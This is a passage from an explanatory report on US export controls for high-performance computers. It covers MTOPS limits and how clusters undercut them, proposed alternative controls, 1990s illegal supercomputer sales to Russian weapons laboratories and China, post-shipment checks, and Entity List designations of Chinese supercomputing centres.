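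If the limit had been fixed at 10,000 MTOPS, by 2004 some new desktop computers would have needed licences, and sellers and officials could not realistically have tracked them. The market-based limits kept the caseload small. In fiscal year 2001, Commerce approved 32 licences for high-performance computers, worth $96.9 million, and denied one. Officials could examine those few buyers closely, but not the customers who bought computers below the limit.

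## Clusters and the failure of limits on single machines

Customers who bought only computers below the limit could assemble a supercomputer by linking them together. The licence requirement applied to each exported machine separately and did not restrict how many a customer could buy. GAO concluded in December 2000 that clustering had made American computer controls ineffective. A few weeks later, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) called the networking of large clusters "the single most important challenge" to controlling computer hardware.

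### Building a supercomputer from ordinary parts

By 2000 a cluster needed no part that was hard to buy. Its builder had five things to do:

1. Buy a number of ordinary computers, each with its own processor, memory and disk.
2. Put a network card in each computer and connect it by cable to a switch, a box that passes messages between machines.
3. Install an operating system such as Linux, which anyone can download free, and software that lets programs on different machines send each other data.
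4. Divide the problem. To simulate the airflow around a wing, for example, each computer takes one block of air and calculates the next instant for every cube inside it.
5. Have each computer send its neighbours the figures along the edges of its block, then repeat the calculation and the exchange for every later instant.

In February 2000, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found that such clusters had become much easier to develop over the previous three years. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most commercial parallel computers, because both used the same system software. Computer science departments around the world taught the methods.

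### Sixty-four personal computers and a limit of 28,000

Suppose a university in China bought 64 personal computers in the autumn of 2000, each with one 3,500-MTOPS processor, among the fastest then on general sale. The Tier 3 limit was 28,000 MTOPS, eight times the rating of each machine, so the seller needed no licence. It also did not have to notify the Commerce Department, which required advance notice only above 12,500 MTOPS.

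The 64 ratings add up to 224,000 MTOPS, eight times the limit. If the university had ordered one 30,000-MTOPS computer instead, the seller would have had to apply for a licence. Only a limit below 3,500 MTOPS would have covered the 64 machines, and it would also have covered every other computer built around the same processor.

But the university could not use all of those 224,000 MTOPS. GAO warned against multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors in a cluster, because the result leaves out the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results. If each computer takes one second to calculate its block of air for one instant and two seconds to exchange results with its neighbours, it calculates for only a third of the time, and the cluster's useful speed is about 75,000 MTOPS.

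Adding computers doesn't remove this delay. With 128 machines, each block is half as large and takes half a second to calculate. If the exchange still takes two seconds, each instant takes 2.5 seconds instead of three, so twice as many computers do the work only 20 percent faster.

Livermore similarly estimated that good clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers in which each processor has its own memory. At that rate, 24 of the university's computers would have matched a single machine at the 28,000-MTOPS limit, and all 64 would have far exceeded it.

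Some problems lose much less, such as the search for a cipher's key. Computers sharing that search hardly need to communicate, so their ratings come closer to adding up. Senator Robert Bennett described an extreme case at a Senate hearing in March 2001, *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The internet provider Juno planned to run calculations as screen savers on its free subscribers' idle computers, and believed that together they might form the world's fastest supercomputer. Bennett pointed out that a hostile government might use such a service without anyone exporting a computer to it.

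### The evidence that the limits had failed

In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000. The Tier 3 limit was less than half that, even after the government raised it that year. Livermore said that controlling individual computers was inconsistent when clusters could outperform them, and warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

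GAO did not explain how the figure of 70,000 MTOPS had been calculated. If it was a sum of ratings, the one-third estimate would reduce it to about 23,000 MTOPS, below the new limit. But Livermore described 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS as the performance of "effective parallel computers", which suggests that it meant usable speed. Jeffrey Phillips, a GAO analyst, told the Senate hearing that the figure was a ceiling only for mass-market parts. Builders had reached considerably higher levels with proprietary or export-controlled parts.

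The evidence from Tier 3 countries was thinner. GAO published a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, but gave no speed for it. The photograph proves that an Indian research centre could build a cluster, but not that it exceeded the limit or had a military use. GAO also found an Indian computer facility that advertised a new design based on clustered workstations and commercially available network equipment. This is more worrying, because the facility was on the Entity List as a possible contributor to weapons programmes.

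Officials at Los Alamos, another nuclear weapons laboratory, said that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters. The laboratory's staff were in contact with builders who were solving the same kinds of technical problems as the American laboratories. The Cox Committee, a House committee that investigated technology transfers to China, had found in 1999 that Chinese users were clustering less powerful computers, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. But the committee called such substitutes "difficult and imperfect".

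A classified 1994 study had warned the government that advances in computing would seriously weaken export controls by the turn of the century. In two reports to Congress in 2000, the president described clusters as affordable and said that foreign users could build them from products on general sale. Yet officials based that year's limits on forecasts for single machines, and neither report mentioned that clusters already exceeded the new limits. GAO said that admitting this would have shown that the control system was ineffective.

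### What a cluster cost its owner

Livermore estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the price of the computers. If the university's 64 machines had cost $2,000 each, the cluster would have cost about $141,000 to $166,000.

The Los Alamos officials stressed that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A laboratory may have hundreds of separate problems waiting for computer time, and somebody has to schedule them and move data between the processors, disks and archives. American laboratories paid manufacturers for software that did this automatically. Without it, staff had to do the work by hand. Livermore thought this might trouble India and China less, because they had plenty of skilled workers at low wages.

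These drawbacks explain an apparent contradiction in GAO's position. In 2000 it called the limits ineffective, but in 2002 it criticised the government for raising them to 190,000 MTOPS. It argued that clusters were still slower and took more effort to use than single machines, and that the higher limit let countries of concern avoid these drawbacks by buying a complete machine. Limits on single machines could therefore make a rival's work slower and more laborious, even though they could not cap its total computing power.

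Defense Department offices disagreed about how much this delay mattered. According to GAO, two of the department's senior technology offices believed that countries of concern could build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made all hardware controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought those countries still faced significant obstacles. An October 2001 Defense study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American manufacturers' machines. It concluded that foreign clusters did not justify removing controls from every class of fast computer.

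The State Department thought clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of applications. It pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were replacing central mainframes with networks of computers. The department's view does not necessarily conflict with the Defense study. A cluster can be worse than a supercomputer overall and still be good enough for designing weapons, since the designers can wait longer for an answer.

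### Which military problems needed a single machine?

Controls on single machines could still matter for military work that clusters did badly. The president's report of August 2000 said that a small number of applications still required traditional computers, but it did not identify them. Members of the Commerce Department's advisory committee and a Defense official described two kinds to GAO. In some problems, each step depends on the previous result, so the work cannot be divided among many machines. Others arise in battle, where a late answer is useless.

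Phillips made the same distinction between research and battle at the Senate hearing. A designer can leave a cluster running for longer, but a commander needs information processed as events unfold. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, battlefield management favours large machines that can take in data from many sources at once, but clusters can do some of the computing needed to create the software, and ordinary laptops can run it in the field.

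In 2002 the State Department wrote that "a few algorithms" did not run efficiently on clusters, again without naming them. Defense officials told GAO that their department kept no inventory of its national security applications. They doubted that one would be useful, or even possible to compile.

The government had a list of 194 military applications from the 1998 Stanford study. GAO's written testimony to the Senate hearing said that computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS could run all but four of them. Three-dimensional models of submarines and of armour needed about 70,000. If clusters could reach such speeds on every application, controls on single machines would have protected little. But experts told GAO that a cluster's performance depended on the application, and the Pentagon's technical report on the subject did not address this.

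Without a list of the problems that clusters could not handle, officials could not show which computers were still worth controlling. A general statement that such problems existed could justify keeping some limit, but did not help them decide where to set it.

### Seven other ways to rate a machine

GAO collected twelve ideas from government agencies, weapons laboratories and computer companies for replacing or repairing the controls. It described the ideas but did not assess whether they were feasible. Seven would have changed how officials decided whether a computer was fast enough to need a licence.

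| Idea | How it would have worked | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counting processors | A licence for computers with, say, eight or more processors | No more accurate than MTOPS, and no agreed definition of a processor |
| Power dissipation | A ratio of watts per MTOPS to the size of the computer's box | Equally fast computers could get different ratings because of their boxes, power supplies and disk drives |
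| Common benchmark | A timed test, such as Linpack | Results change with the operating system, and designers could get around the test |
| Sales index | A limit that rises as new processors enter mass production | Unreliable sales data, and no link to national security |
| TOP500 index | A licence for any computer above a chosen rank | The ranking itself depends on a benchmark |
| Attainable performance | A rating based on the most processors a computer can hold | Newer processors could still raise its speed after delivery |
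| Memory bandwidth | A rating based on how fast data moves between processor and memory | The Defense Department was still developing the method |

None of these would have stopped a customer from linking several computers that each fell below the new limit.

The bandwidth proposal at least took clusters into account. It aimed to separate mass-market computers from the specialised machines made by Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could solve military problems that a cluster could not. Officials would have stopped trying to control mass-market computers and concentrated on the specialised machines. Industry experts estimated that manufacturers sold only about 300 specialised machines a year, compared with millions of ordinary workstations and servers. This was probably the most promising of the seven proposals, but the Defense Department gave GAO no further details because it was still reviewing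 the idea.

### Five ideas that went beyond the single machine

One proposal was to control the network equipment that turns separate computers into a cluster, such as switches and interface cards. Officials and industry representatives objected that this equipment was already cheap and on sale worldwide. The controls could work only if all of it came from the United States or from countries that had agreed to enforce American rules, but factories in many other countries could make it. Companies thought governments could control only some high-end equipment, whose buyers depended on the manufacturer for support. Controlling that equipment might have kept a rival from building the best clusters, but it would not have kept a rival from building one like the university's.

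McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a related option that was not on GAO's list. Officials would have judged a country's existing networks before approving sales, on the theory that a country with poor connections could do little with fast computers. But the country could improve its networks later.

The Defense Department preferred to control software. A department report of 2 February 2001 found that buyers had been able to get around the MTOPS limits easily since late 1999. It recommended abandoning the limits and protecting programs written specifically for national security, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). Defense officials also told GAO about possible technical protections, such as programs that would run only on an authorised machine or destroy themselves if someone tampered with them.

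In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), a reporter asked why software should be easier to control than hardware when it can cross borders more easily. Rudy DeLeon, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that the important programs were highly specialised and mostly relied on classified test data. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department added that they were "already classified, already controlled". This answer was reasonable, but it meant that the new policy would add little to existing protection.

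The software needed to build a cluster remained uncontrolled. Lindahl (2001), in *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers*, a message to a mailing list of cluster builders, noted that Iraq could use one freely available package to build a machine above the limit. He did not want the package controlled, and predicted chaos in the market if the government tried. Most officials and companies that GAO consulted also thought it impractical to control general-purpose software. Protecting weapons software could still limit what a cluster could be used for, but it would not hinder a country that had written its own. Russia and China, which had both designed and tested nuclear weapons, were the most likely to have done so.

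Another idea was to fit each exported computer with a device that would monitor it and report to a command centre in the United States. The buyer would have had to cooperate, and legitimate customers might have bought elsewhere to protect their privacy. Watching many computers and sending back the data could also have required more resources than the government had. Officials from the weapons laboratories and the Energy Department warned that a buyer left alone with the device could secretly tamper with it.

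Even an intact device could not have identified the application a computer was running. Usage logs had the same weakness during the Cold War. Tagging only the fastest machines would not have detected clusters, so the government would also have had to tag personal computers and ordinary servers, which companies sold by the million.

As a simpler response, Livermore discussed raising the limit to the level that clusters could then reach, 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, and revising it as networks improved. This would have ended the inconsistency of restricting single computers while leaving clusters unregulated, but only by accepting that the computing power was already available. Critics asked how officials would choose the level and doubted that they could calculate it consistently. Their doubts were reasonable, since a cluster's useful speed depends on the problem it is solving.

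The last idea was for the Defense Department to work out what military advantages rivals might gain from fast computers and how American forces could counter them. This could help even if export controls failed. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was to keep the American military supplied with the latest technology, and Defense said it already assessed foreign threats continuously. According to GAO, neither department said whether Defense had identified any threat from high-performance computing or done anything to counter one.

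### Why none became a remedy

The Clinton administration came closest to adopting Livermore's proposal. In January 2001 it raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000 MTOPS, which Podesta described in the White House briefing as the level that "relatively unskilled individuals" could reach by networking uncontrolled computers. Reinsch said this limit was equivalent to 32 Pentium III processors. That is about 2,660 MTOPS per processor, but he did not say whether the figure allowed for the time that linked processors lose exchanging data.

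The Defense Department had also calculated what clusters would be able to do at the end of 2001 rather than in January. GAO objected that Tier 3 countries would be able to buy computers with this performance almost a year before they could assemble clusters that matched it. The change matched the limit to a forecast of cluster performance but gave the government no new way to restrict clusters.

The administration wanted to remove most hardware controls in the longer term because it had concluded that no effective measure existed. GAO told the Senate hearing that the support for this conclusion was inadequate. The Pentagon's technical report had rejected some alternatives as too expensive and complicated without estimating their cost. Defense officials could not provide evidence for the report's claim that Tier 3 countries had the expertise to build clusters of any speed. GAO had not evaluated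 the alternatives either, and its witness, Susan Westin, agreed with the committee's chairman that nobody had.

Officials also could not replace MTOPS on their own authority, because the 1998 defence authorisation act required the government to use it for Tier 3 exports. President Clinton asked Congress to repeal the relevant provisions, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207. Experts disagreed about whether a replacement was possible. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in April 2001 that no single figure could adequately measure a system's performance, and recommended ending these controls.

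GAO had recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to examine all the options. It later recorded this as done, because government and industry specialists met in 2004 and agreed on adjusted peak performance (APP), the measure that replaced MTOPS in 2006. But GAO described their task as finding a new way to measure computer performance, which was much narrower than the review it had requested. APP corrected some of the faults of MTOPS, but exporters still rated a cluster linked by an ordinary network by the speed of its fastest machine. GAO also records that the Defense Department took no action on its recommendation about countermeasures.

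## Leaving the seller to judge the buyer: the 1990s cases

Under the 1996 rules, the sale of a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country needed a licence only if the buyer or the purpose was military or connected with weapons of mass destruction. The government no longer reviewed these sales in advance, so the exporter had to judge whether the buyer or purpose required a licence.

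The 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers was well below the level that the Stanford study considered uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. According to GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee in April 1997, they accepted that such computers might be harder to control, but did not want the United States to support proliferation or certain military efforts. A rule with that aim can be worth having even if the buyer finds a similar computer elsewhere, but it works only if American sellers can recognise a military buyer.

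### How a company was supposed to know

The Commerce Department gave exporters a list of warning signs and urged them to call if they had doubts about a customer. But some industry and government officials concluded that companies lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones in some Tier 3 countries, particularly China. GAO noted that sometimes only the government had it.

The new rules also made careless sales harder to punish. Before 1996, exporters needed a licence for every destination except Japan, so an unlicensed shipment was itself evidence of a violation. Afterwards, as the Cox Committee noted in 1999, the government also had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, of the buyer's military or weapons work. The regulations treated deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but officials still had to prove the avoidance. Johnston quotes Gary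 Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, who called the arrangement a "dishonor system" that rewarded exporters for staying ignorant.

Most sales now left no licensing file. GAO counted 395 approved computer licences in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Commerce's *High Performance Computers* gives lower figures, 306 and 20, but shows a similarly steep fall. In their reports on unlicensed sales, some exporters named a reseller as the end user. One company listed "resale" as the intended use of several computers. Another required its resellers by contract to identify the final customer, so a seller could get this information by insisting on it.

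### Four computers for Chelyabinsk-70

In the autumn of 1995, two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell computers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. According to press reports cited by GAO, the companies were IBM and Convex, and the computers were intended for monitoring groundwater and air pollution.

The following summer Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, wrote to the US Secretary of Energy to complain about the restrictions. He also asked about buying another machine, a Convex SPP 2000, which could reach 22,275 MTOPS with 64 processors. When the secretary asked what it was for, Mikhailov answered that it would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile. He said the computers in the pending applications would do civilian work at the weapons laboratories.

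Commerce returned the applications "without action", saying it had too little information about how the laboratories would use the computers. Returning an application neither approves nor denies a licence, but it blocks the sale unless the exporter applies again and gets one. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the sales were inconsistent with American policy, which opposed supplying powerful computers to anyone who directly or indirectly supported nuclear weapons work.

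By then Chelyabinsk-70 already had American computers. Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, had sent it four, worth $650,000, in September 1996, according to the Arms Control Association. The Bureau of Export Administration later charged that the sale did not qualify for the general licence the company had used. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* reports that the computers went through a Moscow distributor, the Canadian firm Catalyst Silicon Solutions. In a statement the following February, Silicon Graphics (1997) said it had understood that the customer would use them for environmental research, much the same purpose as in the stalled applications.

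The customer's official name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics (VNIITF), does not suggest weapons, but its work was public knowledge. Commerce itself had published a directory of Russian military sites for American exporters in 1995, which gave the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons" and listed no civilian products. Johnston adds that the institute's website described its work on nuclear explosives, though he wrote more than a year after the sale and does not say when the page appeared.

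Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, admitted "serious judgmental errors" and said the company had been naive not to know that VNIITF was Chelyabinsk-70. Milhollin rejected this excuse. In his testimony, the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*, he called a company memorandum of 15 January 1997, which named VNIITF as the buyer, proof that Silicon Graphics had known where the computers were going. The memorandum shows only that the company had its customer's official name, not that its staff connected the name with a weapons laboratory. They could have made the connection by looking in Commerce's directory.

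The sale became notorious because Mikhailov boasted about it. In February 1997, according to Johnston, he announced that his ministry had the computers and that they were for Chelyabinsk-70. He said they were "10 times faster than any previously available in Russia". Ministry officials said the ministry would use the computers to maintain the nuclear stockpile, since the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibited test explosions. Milhollin told Congress that without the boast Americans would probably never have learned of the sale. He may have been right about the public, but the January memorandum shows that Silicon Graphics was discussing the sale with Commerce before the date Johnston gives for the announcement.

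Press reports put the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. GAO estimated that Chelyabinsk-70 could combine its new machines into a cluster of about 9,000 MTOPS, and that other purchases Mikhailov had mentioned could raise this to about 14,000. Judging from export records, the most powerful computers Russian weapons laboratories had owned before were probably rated at no more than 3,500 MTOPS, and perhaps much less. The 14,000-MTOPS cluster would, by its rating, have reached the range that the Stanford researchers had given for simulating a nuclear blast.

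The legal case lasted until 2003, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Silicon Graphics had pleaded guilty to two felony charges and would pay a $1 million criminal fine. The company also paid the maximum civil penalty of $182,000, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The bureau barred it from exporting to Russia for three years but suspended the ban on condition of good behaviour. Silicon Graphics agreed not to use the licence exception to ship computers to Russia during those three years.

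### IBM and Arzamas-16

Arzamas-16 also obtained American computers in 1996. A senator at a 1997 U.S. Senate hearing said Russia's weapons laboratories had five American supercomputers, four of them from Silicon Graphics. A year later IBM's Moscow subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, admitted selling 17 high-performance computers to Arzamas-16. Miller (1998) reported in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil-field research. The subsidiary admitted it had reason to believe the laboratory would use them to design, build or test nuclear weapons. Russia declined to return the computers.

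IBM had less excuse than Silicon Graphics because, if the press reports about the 1995 applications were right, it already knew that sales to these laboratories needed a licence and that the government was reluctant to grant one. Headquarters did not apply that knowledge because the Moscow staff gave it a false account.

A judge fined the subsidiary $8.5 million on 31 July 1998, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). The bureau added a $171,000 civil penalty and a two-year export ban, which it suspended, noting that the company had cooperated fully. An IBM computer sold to the Russian ministry through a European distributor had cost $7 million, according to press reports. If that sale was part of the same case, the fine probably wiped out the profit.

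### The institute in Changsha

A computer sold through a reseller could be diverted, as happened in China. On 26 December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer changed hands again before delivery and went to the "Changsha Science and Technology Institute" in March 1997. The reseller told Sun that this was an educational institute that would use the machine for teaching and research.

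A Commerce official, Frank Deliberti, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any connection with the military. It later telephoned to say that no such institute existed and that the end-use statements were fictitious. It said the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, reportedly part of the commission that ran China's defence research and industry. The ministry also said that Sun had known of Yuanwang's military ties. Because the ministry had changed its story, that accusation deserves caution.

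Sun got the computer back in November 1997. The Cox Committee, which tells this story, reported that Commerce was still investigating in 1999.

The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* reports that Silicon Graphics had also shipped a computer to China without a licence in spring 1996, and that it was about twice as powerful as the one the company sold to Russia. As the Bureau of Industry and Security described it, the 2003 settlement covered missing reports on Chinese sales but no illegal export to China.

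Illegal sales also happened under the stricter rules in force before the 1996 relaxation. In 1992 a Texas company, New World Transtechnology, sent controlled computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory. It pleaded guilty four years later and paid a $10,000 fine. The 1996 relaxation removed government review from many more sales.

### Ten days' notice

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Samuel Berger, President Clinton's national security adviser, called the new computer provisions an "unacceptable limit" on presidential authority and threatened a veto, but the White House later dropped the threat. Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997. The text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* sets out the procedure:

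1. An exporter planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country notifies Commerce.
2. Within 24 hours Commerce passes the notice to the departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.
3. Any of these agencies, or Commerce itself, may object in writing within ten days.
4. If one objects, the exporter must obtain a licence. If none does, it may ship.

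Exporters sent 938 notices between 3 February 1998, when the procedure began, and 19 March 1999. The agencies objected to 101 and let 828 go ahead, and Commerce returned nine as incomplete. GAO's figures show that the objections were unevenly distributed. The same act also required checks after delivery, and the figures for those checks cover exports in the year beginning 18 November 1997.

| Country | Notices | Objections | Computers exported | Checks completed |
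|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 95 | 10 | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 33 | 21 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 29 | 20 |
| Others | 207 | 8 | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 390 | 104 |

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department 55, sometimes to the same sale. Commerce raised three and the Energy Department none. Of the arms control agency's 39 objections to sales to China, 29 concerned telecommunications organisations, which agency officials said had close ties with the military. Most of the objections to sales to India followed from US sanctions imposed after India's nuclear tests in May 1998. The State Department also opposed two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds, although Commerce disputed that the procedure allowed this.

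An objection usually stopped the sale. Commerce approved 16 of the 101 resulting applications, with conditions, and denied six. It returned the other 79 without action, often because the exporter could not supply more details about the user in time or because the customer had cancelled. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. Johnston cites a June 1997 report that Chinese buyers were already using such machines, rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, and adding circuit boards to make them faster.

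GAO considered the procedure a success because it had identified nine suspect buyers who had previously received computers without a licence. Commerce replied that the nine represented only 2.61 percent of those earlier exports. The evidence is weaker still because the agencies opposed four of the nine, all Indian buyers, over the new sanctions. Earlier sellers may therefore have missed possible military or weapons connections in only five cases, four in China and one in Israel.

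### Looking after delivery

The act also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS sent to a Tier 3 country. Inspectors recorded the serial number, looked for upgrades, and asked who could use the machine remotely. They also noted whether the security seemed too strict for a commercial site and looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work.

Commerce completed checks on 27 percent of the computers exported in the first year and reported that all 104 were favourable. That total excluded an unfinished check, which had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Outside China, inspectors had checked roughly half the machines.

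China accounted for 190 of the 286 missing checks. It had long refused American inspections as an infringement of its sovereignty, and agreed to allow them only in June 1998. GAO gives three reasons for the gap:

- The exporter had shipped 105 of the computers before the agreement, which China did not apply to earlier sales.
- Another 82 lacked a Chinese end-user certificate, a document from the trade ministry that a check required. Commerce did not make exporters obtain one for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS until early 1999.
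- Requests to check the remaining three were still pending.

Commerce said that seeking access to the first two groups would be futile and would waste its limited staff. It also complained that the required checks took agents away from investigations, but it could not give GAO an example of a check elsewhere that it had missed as a result.

The agreement gave Washington little power. According to the Cox Committee, China treated American requests as non-binding, chose whether and when a visit took place, and allowed none after a computer had been in the country for six months. China's trade ministry carried out the inspection, and American officials could attend only by invitation. GAO found that Britain, Germany and France also did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. But the United States had less reason to trust China's ministry to report a diversion to the Chinese military.

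A visit could confirm a computer's location but not how it was being used. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily hide what the computer was for, and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Experts could learn more from the machine's internal data, but this was expensive and required the user's cooperation. Commerce no longer reviewed usage logs and had made no short-notice visits. These computers had no American guards, unlike the Cray at India's weather centre.

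### The Cox Committee's case

The Cox Committee concluded in 1999 that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. It found that organisations developing Chinese missiles, submarines and aircraft had obtained American machines, and that some might have been diverted, since nobody had effectively verified their use. The committee was more cautious about American computers in nuclear work, saying that China was "almost certain" to use them. It also acknowledged that little information existed about how China used such machines.

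The committee's count of the computers is probably too high. It said China might have received 603 since 1996, but 434 of these were ones that exporters had told Commerce they intended to ship in the first nine months of 1998. According to GAO, exporters shipped only 191 to China in the twelve months to November 1998.

The committee's technical findings also suggest that the danger was limited. It judged that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could help China model changes to its warheads in two dimensions, though their exact value was unclear. A complete three-dimensional model required a million MTOPS or more. The two most powerful American computers exported to China, both licensed in 1998, were only slightly above 10,000 MTOPS.

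The administration had already disputed this view of the risk. Commerce told GAO in 1998 that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that access to them would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce supplied none. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important for developing weapons of mass destruction. China's government said in 1997 that it used its American computers for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and scientific research. That may have been true of most of them, but Washington could not confirm it without the missing checks.

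### Not knowing, not asking and not being able to look

Some sellers could not reasonably have known who their buyer was. A computer company had little chance of discovering a Chinese telephone operator's military ties if only intelligence agencies knew of them. The government can remedy this by sharing what it knows or by making the decision itself. The 1998 act did some of both, since it also told Commerce to set up a procedure for exporters to ask about questionable customers. After the Silicon Graphics sale, officials publicly listed both Russian laboratories, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported, and they later listed Chinese supercomputing centres too. These measures don't help if the government also knows nothing about the buyer. A Defense Department study of November 1998, which the Cox Committee cites, found that officials presumed a buyer legitimate if they had no information about it.

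Silicon Graphics failed to ask a question it could have answered from a public directory. Preventing such failures requires a duty to identify the final user before shipping, even when a distributor makes the sale, and penalties large enough to deter exporters from neglecting to check. The penalties in these cases were mixed. Silicon Graphics paid less than twice the price of the computers, more than six years after the sale, and both companies kept their right to export. An earlier warning might have worked better. When Silicon Graphics shipped, Commerce was considering other companies' applications to export to the same laboratories, and it had the power to tell an exporter that sales to a particular buyer required a licence. But the law kept applications confidential, so an exporter could not count on hearing about its competitors' applications.

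Even a careful seller cannot make a foreign government admit inspectors. Washington has to get that consent before the computer leaves, while it can still block the sale. The 1999 certificate rule was a step toward this, although China still controlled the visits. Inspectors would also need the training and access to examine what the computer had been running, and a list of everyone who could use it remotely. Commerce's later rules for licensed sales required that list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

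The notification system lasted about three years. From 20 March 2001 exporters no longer had to send notices for Tier 3 sales, probably because the notification level had risen to the licence limit of 85,000 MTOPS. By then the law also tied the compulsory checks to the notification level, so raising that level exempted slower computers from both the notices and the checks.

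## Naming the buyer: Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List

In the late 1990s American companies often had to work out for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian customer did military work. The Entity List leaves sellers less to work out, because the government names the customers it restricts. In February 2015 the Commerce Department listed four Chinese organisations behind the Tianhe supercomputers. Since then it has added more national supercomputing centres, along with chip designers and server makers.

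### Getting on the list, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

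This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and a risk alone can meet it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the department did not say that any diversion had occurred.

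The committee can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can block a removal. The committee does not warn organisations before adding them. The bureau explained in 2015 that a warning would encourage them to hurry their purchases or set up aliases and new addresses.

For the supercomputing organisations, a listing means that exporters need a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including goods that appear on no control list. The requirement applies whether the organisation buys the goods, handles them as an intermediary or uses them, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions. Each entry also states how officials will treat applications:

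- Case-by-case review: officials judge each sale on its merits.
- Presumption of denial: officials expect to refuse, and the applicant has to persuade them to make an exception.
- Policy of denial: officials intend to refuse, which leaves the applicant even less room for argument.

A listed organisation can ask the committee to remove it, and can offer information and commitments about its conduct. In 2015 the committee removed SATCO GmbH, a name it had listed 14 months earlier because an illegal procurement ring was using it. No company of that name legally existed in Bremen, where the entry placed it, but the listing was hurting an unrelated company also called SATCO. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that the bureau also removed several entities from the China section of the list in November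 2025.

### Ordinary parts for Tianhe

China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors and circuit boards. As with clusters, export limits on the speed of finished computers do little to stop a buyer from assembling a supercomputer from parts.

The Chinese university in the earlier example bought 64 personal computers. If the Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List, the seller would have needed a licence for even the first computer, and for the network cables.

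### The reasons given

| In force | Organisations added | Stated reason | Review of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | NUDT; national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | American parts in machines believed to serve nuclear explosive work | Case by case |
| 24 June 2019 | Sugon and three affiliates; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military users and ownership; affiliates' links to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
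| 8 April 2021 | National centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip designers | Support for military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
| 25 March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries; Nettrix and three other manufacturers | Supercomputers for military use; exascale development and manufacturing for Sugon | Policy of denial |
| 25 March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and one other organisation | AI models and chips for defence | Presumption of denial |

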